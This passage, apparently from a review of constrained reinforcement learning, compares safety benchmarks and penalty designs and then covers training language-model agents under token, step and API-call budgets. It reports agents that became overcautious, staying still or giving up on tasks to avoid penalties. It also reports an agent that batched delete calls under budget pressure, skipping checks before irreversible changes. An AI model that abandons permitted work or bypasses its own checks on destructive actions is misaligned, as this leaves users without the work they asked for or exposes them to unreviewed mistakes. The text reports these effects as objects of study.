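Researchers compare these algorithms mainly in simulators, where a crash does no damage and the software can count every unsafe step. Safety Gym, released in 2019, set the pattern for these comparisons. Its three robots (a simple point-like body, a car and a four-legged machine) reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode and compared CPO with multiplier versions of standard algorithms. The simpler multiplier methods mostly kept cost near the limit, while CPO often exceeded it.

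*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found similar results. The multiplier methods it tested were the safest overall, although they had difficulty learning the task with robot arms. Methods in the CPO family earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but were less safe than the multiplier methods, especially on complex robots.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software because the original relied on a library that stopped receiving updates after 2021. They added robots, teams of agents, better camera input and new tasks, such as running under a speed limit, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Safety Gym's limit of 25 carried over and appears as a constant in the example code of *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for SafePO, the accompanying algorithm library.

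### Eight methods in CRAX

CRAX runs on graphics processors. On three tasks that it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues measured peaks of 340,000 to about a million simulated steps per second for CRAX and 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The evaluation has eight tasks. A point robot reaches goals, follows a circle or pushes a block. A humanoid runs under a speed limit or crouches below a low ceiling, a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged robot steps between hazards, and an arm reaches for a target. Each task has three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in each setting with ten random seeds, using 500 million steps per run. They considered a method safe in a setting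 if its mean cost per episode was below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won.

| Method | Mean cost below 25 | Mean cost below 30 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 12% | 2 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 100% | 1 |
| Sauté | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 100% | 8 |
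| FOCOPS | 83% | 96% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 92% | 3 |

The column for a cost below 30 is a recount of their detailed results. At this looser threshold, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian have no failures, because P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0 and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure had a cost of 25.3. An engineer could probably correct such small excesses by training with a slightly lower limit. The looser threshold doesn't help plain PPO, the fixed penalty or Sauté, which exceeded the limit by much more when they failed.

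The fixed penalty had a weight of 1 everywhere, which was too low for some tasks and too high for others. In the block-pushing task, agents trained with it had a cost ranging from 151 at the easiest level to 418 at the hardest. In the humanoid speed task, their cost was never above 1.5, so they used almost none of their allowance. They were safe on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but on only two at the hardest.

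PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but often earned little reward. At the middle level of Point Goal, where the point robot visits a series of goals, it scored 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, less than a third of its allowance, while FOCOPS scored 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

P3O won more settings than any other method, though only a third of the total. Some of the wins are weak evidence of safe learning. At the hardest level of the six-legged task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO, because no safe method had learned to walk. Plain PPO won two settings, where its cost happened to stay below the limit of 25 without any constraint. At the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any method, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a cost of 24.9.

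Sauté's poor result may be due to its configuration. Tomilin and colleagues discounted its budget with a factor of 0.99, which makes any unused budget grow during the episode. Sootla and colleagues simply subtracted costs from the budget in their own experiments. Raising the factor to 0.999 on the easiest Point Goal level cut the cost from 93.6 to 0.2, but the reward also fell, from 34.6 to −0.6. A much larger penalty for exceeding the budget also brought the cost under the limit and the reward below zero. The tests did not include a factor of 1, so they provide little evidence about Sauté in its original form.

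### The price of safety

The two Point Goal paths described earlier, with 33 and 31 goals, came from PPO and CRPO at the easiest level. The same pattern held over many episodes. On average, CRPO earned 9% less reward than PPO and incurred a quarter of the cost.

Staying safe reduced reward more in the circling task. At the hardest level, PPO followed the ideal circle, which lies outside the permitted area, for a whole episode. CRPO followed a tighter loop inside the boundary and brushed one hazard. Its average reward was 67, about half of PPO's 128.

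Plain PPO's score doesn't always show how much reward is available, though. At the middle level of Point Goal, it scored 30, less than half the score of FOCOPS, which stayed within the limit. That level introduces solid obstacles, so a robot that avoids them may also get stuck less often. But this can't fully explain the gap, because PPO-Lagrangian avoided hazards too and scored only 16.7. The difference between a constrained method and plain PPO therefore reflects both the reward given up for safety and how well each method happened to train.

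### Settings and random seeds

PPO-Lagrangian's low reward comes partly from its clip value, a setting unrelated to safety that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip value from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest block-pushing level, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. The PID method and P3O improved to about the same reward. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip value, got a reward of 50 with its usual settings. The main comparison used a clip value of 0.3 throughout, so it probably understates the reward that PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O can reach on this task.

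These trials covered three tasks at one difficulty level, with three seeds each, and results from so few seeds can be misleading. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds at the easiest level to see how uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, the number used in the main comparison, it was around ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

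Intervals from a few seeds can also be too narrow. On the arm and block-pushing tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, but later runs did not match them. Sauté won the easiest arm setting with a mean reward of 177 over ten seeds, but averaged only 25 over three seeds with the same listed settings. P3O's lead of two wins over FOCOPS is too small to establish which is better.

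### Learning from images

In most of these experiments, the robot receives clean numbers, such as joint angles and distances to nearby objects. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four CRAX methods on small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, this training produced nothing useful, even with plain PPO, which has no cost limit. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with numbers, and less still with a camera outside it. Costs were also harder to keep under the limit with images.

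*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a purely vision-based benchmark with six tasks in the engine of the video game *Doom*. An episode lasts up to 2,100 game ticks, or one minute, and each decision covers four ticks. The table gives average reward and cost at the easiest of three levels, after 500 million training steps with five seeds.

| Task, with the source of cost | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with a PID multiplier |
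|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons (overloading) | 9.7 / 109 | 7.5 / 52 | 9.0 / 50 |
| Gather items (standing on lava) | 52 / 173 | 42 / 52 | 45 / 51 |
| Collect health items (picking up harmful ones) | 51 / 52 | 36 / 5.3 | 38 / 4.9 |
| Shoot enemies (killing bystanders) | 79 / 41 | 29 / 5.6 | 43 / 5.0 |
| Descend a cave (fall damage) | 243 / 476 | 147 / 45 | 232 / 44 |
| Detonate barrels (hurting self or bystanders) | 30 / 14 | 21 / 5.6 | 27 / 5.3 |

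The amount of reward lost to safety again varied widely between tasks. In the cave, PPO jumped straight to the bottom, while the PID agent followed the winding path down and earned only 5% less reward. In the task of shooting enemies, the PID agent earned 45% less, since a rocket's blast can kill a bystander even if the rocket hits its target.

When the designers simplified the images in the weapons task by recolouring every object by type, the PID agent's reward rose by 21% and its cost stayed similar. A larger set of controls made learning harder. With almost the full keyboard and mouse available, PPO-Lagrangian still met its cost limits, but its reward in the cave fell from 147 to 41.

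HASARD also has a version with a limit of zero, in which a violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress. In this version, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks. The designers attribute this to too little exploration, because an agent punished this heavily for its first mistake learns not to try anything.

Training on easier levels first can reduce this overcaution. In HASARD, the PID method reached a reward of 19 on the hardest health-item level after working up through the easier ones, compared with 7 when it trained for the same number of steps on the hardest level alone. The benefit was less consistent in CRAX, where gradual training helped in the low-ceiling and stepping tasks, for example, but not in Point Goal. Starting from a policy already trained on the task without any limit was riskier. In the arm task, all but one of the methods that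 started this way ended over the limit.

### Sensitivity to the penalty weight

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the penalty weight matters. The researchers trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. They also did runs that adjusted the weight automatically, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

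The updates were rescaled so that a weight of 1 would give reward and cost equal influence in every task. The weight that brought the cost to 25 still differed between tasks, and results varied widely between runs with the same weight. Choosing a weight from the averaged curve was therefore unreliable. In the circling task, for example, the weight that should have produced a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.75.

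*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows how much the usable penalty weight varies between tasks. The largest fixed weight that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for a car robot and a running robot, and 30 for a point robot and an ant. These estimates are coarse because the weights tested were roughly a factor of three apart, but a weight that is tolerable for the ant could clearly ruin training on other tasks.

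Small changes can matter within a single task too. In HASARD's cave, the fixed-penalty agent had a cost of about 400 at a weight of 0.5 and about 2 at a weight of 1. In the health-item task, going from 1 to 2 reduced the reward from 18 to zero. (The scores in this set of runs don't match the benchmark's main results, so only comparisons within it are safe.)

Automatic adjustment worked well by comparison. Spoor and colleagues found that the ordinary multiplier rule matched the best fixed weight in two navigation tasks and beat it in two others. They attribute the advantage to differences in how training progressed. The multiplier started near zero, so the robot may have had time to learn the task before the penalty became strong. The duality theorems can't predict this effect because they describe the best policy, not how training reaches it.

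The evidence on PID control is mixed. On HASARD's easiest level, the PID method had a higher reward and a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks. In CRAX, it met the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian did. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner, and changing only the limit sometimes changed which rule was best. However, they tried only one set of PID gains, with the derivative term switched off, and CRAX used a different set.

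Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at several limits, including one where tightening the limit sharply reduces reward and one where it makes little difference. They suggest limits of 15 and 40 for a goal-reaching task and 5 and 400 for most of the speed-limited robots. Researchers who compare methods only at 25 can miss that a different method would do best at 15.

### Limits on resources

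Nearly all of these tasks limit danger rather than resource use. The carrying capacity in HASARD comes closest to a resource limit. In CRAX, the low-ceiling and six-legged tasks subtract squared motor commands from the reward, but this penalty has a fixed weight and isn't recorded separately, so the published results don't show how much effort each policy used.

SafeOR-Gym, which Ramanujam and colleagues released in 2025, tests the same family of algorithms on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Its tasks have limits, in physical units, on inventory, production or energy, and these limits often depend on earlier decisions. A warehouse that holds 100 crates and ships 80 today has only 20 left to ship tomorrow, so a policy that is sensible for each day on its own can still fail over the week.

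This makes operations research a better test of budgeting than a hazard task in which the robot can always avoid the danger. It is still a narrow test, because the planner knows how much stock remains and how much each action will use. A robot with an ageing battery or a language-model agent planning a search has to estimate both.

### A disputed case of long horizons

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary safe methods fail on long-horizon tasks. In their method, ITES, one policy sets a nearby subgoal every few steps, and another moves the robot toward it. A learned cost model steers the subgoals away from hazards, and a learned model of the robot's movement predicts whether the next few actions will be safe.

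In one task, a four-legged "ant" has to walk around a wall to reach a goal in a C-shaped maze. Each step close to a wall counts as 1 toward a limit of 25.

| Method | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% | 15.2 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13.0 |
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% | 41.2 |
| TD3-Lagrangian with easier intermediate goals | 38% | 83.6 |

Four methods met the limit on average, but three of them never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that the robots using those three methods kept their costs low mainly by standing still. An evaluator who looked only at cost would have ranked CUP first. Looking only at success rates creates the reverse problem, which is a good reason to report both.

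The result is weaker evidence about long horizons than the paper suggests. An episode lasts at most 500 steps in the mazes and 100 in SafePusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Gorbov and colleagues call these tasks long-horizon because the robots have many joints and are difficult to control. They call Safety Gym short-horizon because a good policy reaches a goal there in 100 to 200 steps. But CRAX's version of that goal task runs for 1,000 steps. Its humanoid speed task is both longer and more complex than the tasks the paper calls long-horizon, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps and a robot that has 17 controls, compared with the ant's eight.

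The maze mainly tests whether an agent can cope with a misleading reward. The ant is rewarded for being close to the goal but has to walk away from it to get around the wall. Policies without subgoals stop where any further move would reduce their reward. A version of the two-level method without safety components succeeded about as often as ITES in this maze, so the subgoals explain the success, and the safety components explain the lower cost. Neither finding shows what happens when small costs accumulate over thousands of steps.

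Gorbov and colleagues also say that ITES meets its limit consistently across seeds, but their figures don't support this. In the C-shaped maze, they report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 over five seeds. If 17.3 is the standard deviation, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can't vary that much.

### Cost while learning

An agent can behave very unsafely during training and still end up with a safe policy. HASARD maps where one PID agent went during training on the health-item task. The agent first wandered at random, then pursued reward at a high safety cost, then became so cautious that it hardly moved, and finally learned to collect items safely, which is the only stage the final score describes.

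Tomilin and colleagues measured this in CRAX using what they call cumulative violation. It is the average amount by which episodes exceeded the limit over all of training, divided by the limit. Zero means the policy never exceeded the limit, and 1 means the average excess was 25, equal to the limit itself. They reported it for four methods at the easiest level.

P3O learned fastest overall but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except circling. In the humanoid speed task, its cumulative violation was above 1. If every episode ran for its full 2,000 steps, training had 250,000 episodes, and an average excess of 25 per episode adds up to more than 6 million units of cost beyond the limit. Yet P3O's final policy in that task was safe, with a cost of 19.3. PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method also broke the limit during training and met it at the end. FOCOPS never broke the limit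 but barely learned to run.

The PID method had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as Stooke and colleagues designed it to. But PPO-Lagrangian was safe more often at the end of training. On this evidence, an engineer who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy has reason to prefer PPO-Lagrangian, while one who trains on a physical robot has reason to prefer PID control.

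The size of the overshoot also depends on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same speed-limited ant in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the reward ended near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. But training in CRAX reached these values after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the limit by less on the way. The two simulators handle contact with the ground differently and use different versions of the algorithm. If the amount of violation during training differs between two simulations of the same task, neither is a good guide to how often a real robot would fall or collide.

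Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should matter when all of it happens in simulation. An engineer could keep the best policy that appears at any point and deploy it. Ji and colleagues, however, expect more agents to learn directly in the real world, because simulators can't reproduce all of its complexity. Some current methods would need changes first. ITES, for example, begins with 30,000 random steps to train its models of costs and movement, during which nothing keeps the robot away from hazards.

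### What a simulator leaves out

In all of these experiments, the simulator has the location of every hazard and reports the exact cost of each step immediately. An algorithm that learns to keep this cost below 25 has solved only part of the problem, because on a real site a sensor may miss a collision, damage may appear weeks later, and the cost will leave out some hazards that nobody thought of. HASARD states that an agent that excels at its tasks would be nowhere near ready to drive a car or assist a person.

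The cost limits have no physical basis. CRAX applies the same limit of 25 to the arm's episodes of 200 steps and the humanoid's episodes of 2,000. If each unsafe step costs 1, the arm may touch hazards for an eighth of its time, while the humanoid may move too fast for only an eightieth. In simulated time, that is half a second out of 4 for the arm and less than half a second out of 30 for the humanoid. In some settings the limit doesn't restrict the robot, such as the easiest low-ceiling level, where plain PPO's mean cost of 20.2 is below the limit.

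Cost limits differ between studies. Gorbov and colleagues set the limit at 40 for the Safety Gym tasks and 200 for a W-shaped maze. In the maze, ITES had a mean cost of 183, which counts as safe under that limit, although the ant spent at least 37% of a 500-step episode too close to a wall and reached the goal only 35% of the time.

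## Experiments training language-model agents under resource budgets

Most training experiments that penalise a language-model agent's behaviour target resource use rather than hazards. Tokens, tool calls and steps are easy to count, and they cost money on every task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the number of output tokens as a key determinant of what the model costs to run. Agents can often solve harder tasks when they think for longer and take more actions, so rewarding only success gives them little incentive to stop early. Developers have therefore begun to include resource use in the reward.

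### Shortening a single answer

Much of this work concerns one answer at a time, usually to a mathematics problem. Lamb and colleagues count L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, among those that train a model to keep to a token budget. They trace another common approach to DAPO, a training system that penalises answers for coming close to a maximum length. If L is the maximum and W is the width of a window below it, DAPO subtracts

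min(1, max(0, (length − (L − W))/W))

from a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a window of 2,000, a correct answer keeps its full reward up to 8,000 tokens, gets 0.5 at 9,000 and nothing at 10,000. The slope means that a model whose answers are all slightly too long still earns more by making them a little shorter.

Lamb and colleagues cite DLER (2025) for a blunter rule, which cuts off each answer at the limit and scores whatever the model has written by then. Laconic (2026) applies constrained reinforcement learning to length, so the designer sets a limit instead of a fixed penalty weight.

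Training can also change the length of answers by accident. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The original version divides each answer's update by its length. If two wrong answers both score 1 below average, each token gets a correction of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Because this penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers, wrong answers can become longer during training. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length.

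DeepSeek found the opposite bias, toward short answers. Its system generates many answers in parallel and starts training once enough have finished, so short answers dominate the first batches. DeepSeek sometimes discards short answers that finish early to keep the model from overfitting to them.

### One budget for many turns

An agent that works on a task over many turns under a single budget must decide how much to use on the current turn before it is clear what later turns will need. Shorter turns can still use more tokens in total if there are more of them, as 30 turns of 200 tokens use more than 10 turns of 400. Brief reasoning can also raise the total if it leads to a badly chosen tool call that the agent has to repeat. If the budget counts turns or tool calls instead of tokens, the length of the text may not matter.

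In DeepSeek's results, using more tokens improved success less consistently on agent tasks than on single questions. Its model accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. On eight benchmarks of single questions, raising the setting from 25 to 100 made answers two to three times as long, and accuracy never fell. On one set of very hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On two coding benchmarks where the model worked as an agent, higher settings always used more tokens, but the success rate rose unevenly, sometimes levelling off or falling.

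### Penalties in large models

DeepSeek trained this effort setting with a penalty that is linear in the number of reasoning tokens:

penalty = min(cap, k × tokens/reference length)

The weight k shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises. Training compares answers only if they share the same prompt and effort level, so it never compares a long answer at high effort with a short one at low effort.

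A model should keep reasoning until the next token adds less to its chance of success than it adds to the penalty. The exponential form makes sense because, if the benefit of further reasoning also decays exponentially, the best length rises linearly with the effort setting. Suppose 25 extra points of effort divide the penalty weight by e (about 2.7), and the benefit of reasoning on some problem falls by the same factor every 2,000 tokens. Then those 25 points add 2,000 tokens to the best length. On a harder problem, where the benefit takes 10,000 tokens to fall that far, they add 10,000.

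Unlike the effort setting, a fixed token budget can't adjust to the problem, but the effort setting doesn't guarantee a maximum number of tokens. DeepSeek states that it imposes no hard budget. Once an answer reaches the cap, further tokens don't increase the penalty.

According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, uses a step penalty, a fixed penalty for any answer that exceeds the limit, however far over it goes. The developers trained a separate expert model for each effort level, then distilled these into a single model by training it to imitate them all. K3 launched with maximum effort as the default, and its developers promised low and high modes in later updates (Kimi, 2026).

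*ORBIT* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for reasoning at several budgets. The paper's reason for the imitation stage is that an expert model gives the final model much more to learn from than a reward does. The expert supplies a separate target for each token, whereas a reward is one number for the whole answer, which training applies equally to every token.

Designers also have to decide whether to apply the penalty to failed attempts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, applies its tool-call penalty to all episodes when training on knowledge work, but only to correct ones when training on search and tool use. Applying the penalty to failures means an agent that expects to fail scores better by giving up quickly, but exempting them lets the agent waste any number of calls on a failed attempt without losing reward.

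### The design of the Lamb study

These developers each chose a penalty for their own model, so their reports do not show which kind of penalty works best. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives under matched conditions. Ten reward the agent in a way that depends on the budget, and the eleventh rewards only task success.

The experiments trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family of released language models. The main environment was AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out errands in simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The other was BabyAI, a grid world described in text, where the agent has to find and move objects while seeing only a 7 × 7 area in front of it.

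The AppWorld budgets covered steps, API calls (requests to the apps) or generated tokens, and the BabyAI budgets covered turns. Each agent learned to manage one resource in one environment, over six budgets. The researchers based the AppWorld budgets on the resource use of an agent trained only for success, so that they ranged from very tight to fairly generous. The step budgets for the 9B model were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

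The agents received their total and remaining budget, along with advice on saving the resource, such as putting several API calls into one block of code when the budget counted steps. The untrained models and the agent trained only for success received the same information and advice.

Training used Dr. GRPO, with groups of eight attempts at the same task and budget. The final AppWorld test had 168 new tasks with four attempts at each, or 672 episodes per budget.

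The researchers report two main measures. Within-budget success is the share of episodes that complete the task without exceeding the budget. Natural compliance is the share that end within budget when nothing outside the agent stops them, whether or not they complete the task.

### Four episodes under six rewards

Suppose the budget is 20 steps. One agent finishes after 16 steps and another after 30, and each may succeed or fail. In the table, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and x is the number of steps used divided by the budget, so x is 0.8 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second.

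| Objective | Reward | Success, 16 steps | Failure, 16 steps | Success, 30 steps | Failure, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the episode cut off at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, x/2) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(0, x − 1)) | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
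| Dual | R − ½ × min(1, max(0, x − 1)) − Λ if x > 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 to 0.25 | −0.25 to −0.75 |

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the Trunc row, the 30-step success scores 0 because the cutoff comes before the agent finishes.

Gate-Neg is the only one of the six that ranks an over-budget success below a failure within budget. Linear-Cost is the only one that penalizes resource use within the budget. It also scores a quick failure higher than a slow one, with −0.05 for giving up after 2 steps and −0.4 for failing after 16. Its name refers to DeepSeek's penalty, but Lamb and colleagues measure resource use against a stated budget, while DeepSeek measures it against a fixed reference length.

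Dual contains two penalties. One grows with the size of the overrun and adapts DAPO's slope, starting at the budget and reaching its maximum at twice the budget. The other, Λ, applies whenever an episode exceeds its budget, by any amount. Training adjusts Λ separately for each budget with the usual multiplier rule, raising it whenever more than 5% of episodes exceed that budget. For the 9B model, if every episode at a given budget goes over, Λ reaches its cap of 0.5 after nine updates. Because of the cap, an over-budget success never scores below a failure within budget, but training may never bring violations down to 5%. The 5% target is also an average over tasks, so the hardest tasks can still account for most of the violations.

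### Success and compliance after training

Telling the untrained models their budget helped them little. With a budget of 36 steps, larger than any used in training, the 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the 4B model completed 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the 9B model stayed within it in fewer than half of its episodes.

Training for success alone helped, but the resulting agent used roughly the same amount of resources regardless of the budget in the prompt. The better budget-dependent rewards improved both within-budget success and natural compliance. Agents trained with them generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget or a harder task. The number of API calls depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget, perhaps because a task needs a certain number of calls however carefully the agent plans.

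Lamb and colleagues ranked the ten budget-dependent rewards by how far each fell short of the highest within-budget success rate at each budget. If the best method succeeds in 60% of episodes and Gate in 57%, for example, Gate's shortfall is 3 percentage points. The averages below cover eight settings: four combinations of environment and resource, each with two model sizes.

| Objective | Mean shortfall, in points | Best at a budget | Within 2 points of the best |
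|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |

The order of the top four means little because most comparisons rest on one training run per method and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one 9B setting with two more random seeds, Sigmoid-Gate's results differed by a few points between runs, more than the 0.9 points separating Dual from Sigmoid-Gate in the table. Averaging over eight settings removes some of this noise, but they give no confidence intervals for the averages.

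Gate's reward is 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else, which is exactly what the test measures. This match makes Gate's result less surprising, although the paper calls it surprisingly good for such a simple reward.

Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance. No method complied perfectly in every setting, so an operator with a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg exceeded the budget, it was usually by a fairly small amount, although neither reward depends on the size of the excess.

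### What over-budget episodes add to training

Trunc and Gate give the same scores to the four example episodes, but Trunc's shortfall was more than twice Gate's. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data that Trunc throws away.

If an agent has 300 tokens left and writes a 500-token step, Trunc ends the episode before that step runs and leaves the step out of training, so the agent gets no feedback on the decision that exceeded the budget. Gate keeps the step in training. If another attempt in the group of eight succeeded within budget, the attempt that went over budget scores below the group's average, and training makes its steps less likely, including the 500-token one.

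This explains less about the steps after the budget runs out. Under Gate, the agent's reward is then fixed at 0, so the corrections to those steps should largely cancel out over many attempts. When the budget counts steps, there is also no oversized step to learn from. Some of Gate's advantage may therefore come from details of the algorithm or from chance.

Over-budget steps are more useful for training when the reward still varies beyond the budget. Early in training, all eight attempts at a task may exceed a tight budget. Trunc and Gate then give every attempt 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If two of the attempts eventually solved the task, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual score them well above the failures, so the agent can first learn to do the task and later learn to do it within budget. These two methods take more computing time than Trunc, which doesn't have to generate any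 over-budget steps.

The same reasoning helps explain why Dual did well even though its two penalties did poorly alone. With only the penalty for exceeding the budget at all, the mean shortfall was 7.46 points. If all eight attempts exceed the budget, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out when training subtracts the group's average. With only the penalty on the size of the overspend, the shortfall was 14.01, the worst of the ten. A success that goes 10% over budget still scores 0.95 under that penalty, so the agent has little incentive to stay within budget, but the test counts the episode as a failure. In Dual, the first penalty gives the agent that incentive, and the second separates small overspends from large ones when every attempt goes over.

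Runs trained with only the size penalty also varied the most. At moderate budgets, three seeds differed by around ten points, although they generally did worse than Sigmoid-Gate except at the loosest budgets.

### How a harsh penalty can cost success

Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg may make agents hesitant near the limit. For example, suppose an agent is about to run out of budget. It can stop with the task unfinished, for a reward of 0, or try to finish. If it tries, it succeeds in time with probability p; otherwise it fails and ends up 10% over budget.

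Under Gate-Neg, trying has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. Under Sigmoid-Gate, the overspend would reduce the reward by about 0.1, so trying is worthwhile if p is above 9%. Under Dual, the threshold is 35% when the price is at its cap and 5% when the price is zero. Under Gate, trying is worthwhile if p is above zero.

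An agent with a 40% chance of success should therefore stop if trained with Gate-Neg and continue if trained with any of the other three. Over 100 such cases, stopping gives up 40 successes and avoids 60 violations, which fits Gate-Neg's high compliance and lower success.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how the operator enforces the budget. If an external cutoff stops the agent at the limit, the 60 violations can't happen, and the 40 successes are lost without preventing any. Gate-Neg makes more sense when only the agent's own behaviour keeps it from exceeding the budget, which is the case Lamb and colleagues recommend it for.

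### Batching, and a possible conflict with safety

Agents with a step budget learned to make more API calls in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, the 9B agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt gave the same advice to combine calls.

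These averages include only episodes that ended within budget. Under a tight budget, episodes with more calls per step are more likely to end in time, so this selection could explain part of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9. It can't easily explain the gap between the objectives, because it applied to all of them.

Sending several moves in one turn also helps in BabyAI. In one episode with a budget of seven turns, the agent planned its route, sent seven moves together to reach a second door, and finished in four turns. Grouping moves is risky because the agent gets no new observation until the whole block has run, and a single unrecognised move cancels the block but still uses up the turn.

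Batching also matters for safety, though the study recorded no hazard costs. Under AppWorld's general instructions, the agent should write small chunks of code and check that everything works before making any irreversible change. According to the step-budget instructions, however, making one call per step wastes budget. In one training episode with two steps left, an agent wrote, "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step," and did so. Nothing suggests that these deletions were wrong. But each combined step removes a chance for the agent to notice a mistake, and a reward based only on success and steps does not penalize that loss.

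A budget can also shift an agent's use from one resource to another. Under a step budget, reasoning tokens did not count up to a fixed allowance per turn, and under an API-call budget, extra turns did not count. Lamb and colleagues leave managing several resources jointly to future work.

### New tasks and remaining doubts

The agents kept their budgeting behaviour on tasks they had not trained on. On 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving new apps, agents trained with the better budget-dependent rewards again generally outperformed untrained agents and those trained for success alone. The 9B agents' within-budget success kept rising as step budgets increased beyond 29, the largest used in training.

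The researchers also tested the agents on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars and contacts. With budgets of 2 to 14 steps and no further training, the pattern was similar. The researchers gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld and nearly the same instructions, so the agents had less to adapt to. They tested this transfer only with step budgets.

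The study leaves out much of what makes budgeting hard in practice. Its environments are simulated and the agent sees its exact remaining budget after every turn, whereas real tools can have changing prices and unpredictable delays. Both models are small and were limited to 512 or 768 reasoning tokens per turn, so the rewards might rank differently for a larger model that plans for longer.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompt, because all training included budget updates and advice in the prompt. The untrained models received this information too, so it was insufficient on its own.

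### Planning under a hard budget

An operator can also control an agent's resource use without retraining it, by adding software that checks or directs each step. This software can enforce a hard limit, whereas none of the trained agents was guaranteed to stay within one. The two systems below were tested on different tasks from those used by Lamb and colleagues, so their scores cannot be compared with the results above.

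*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* presents a planner called INTENT. Whenever the agent proposes a paid tool call, INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call would succeed. A second model estimates each call's chance of returning the result the agent needs. INTENT then divides each call's price by that chance, on the assumption that the agent will retry the call until it succeeds.

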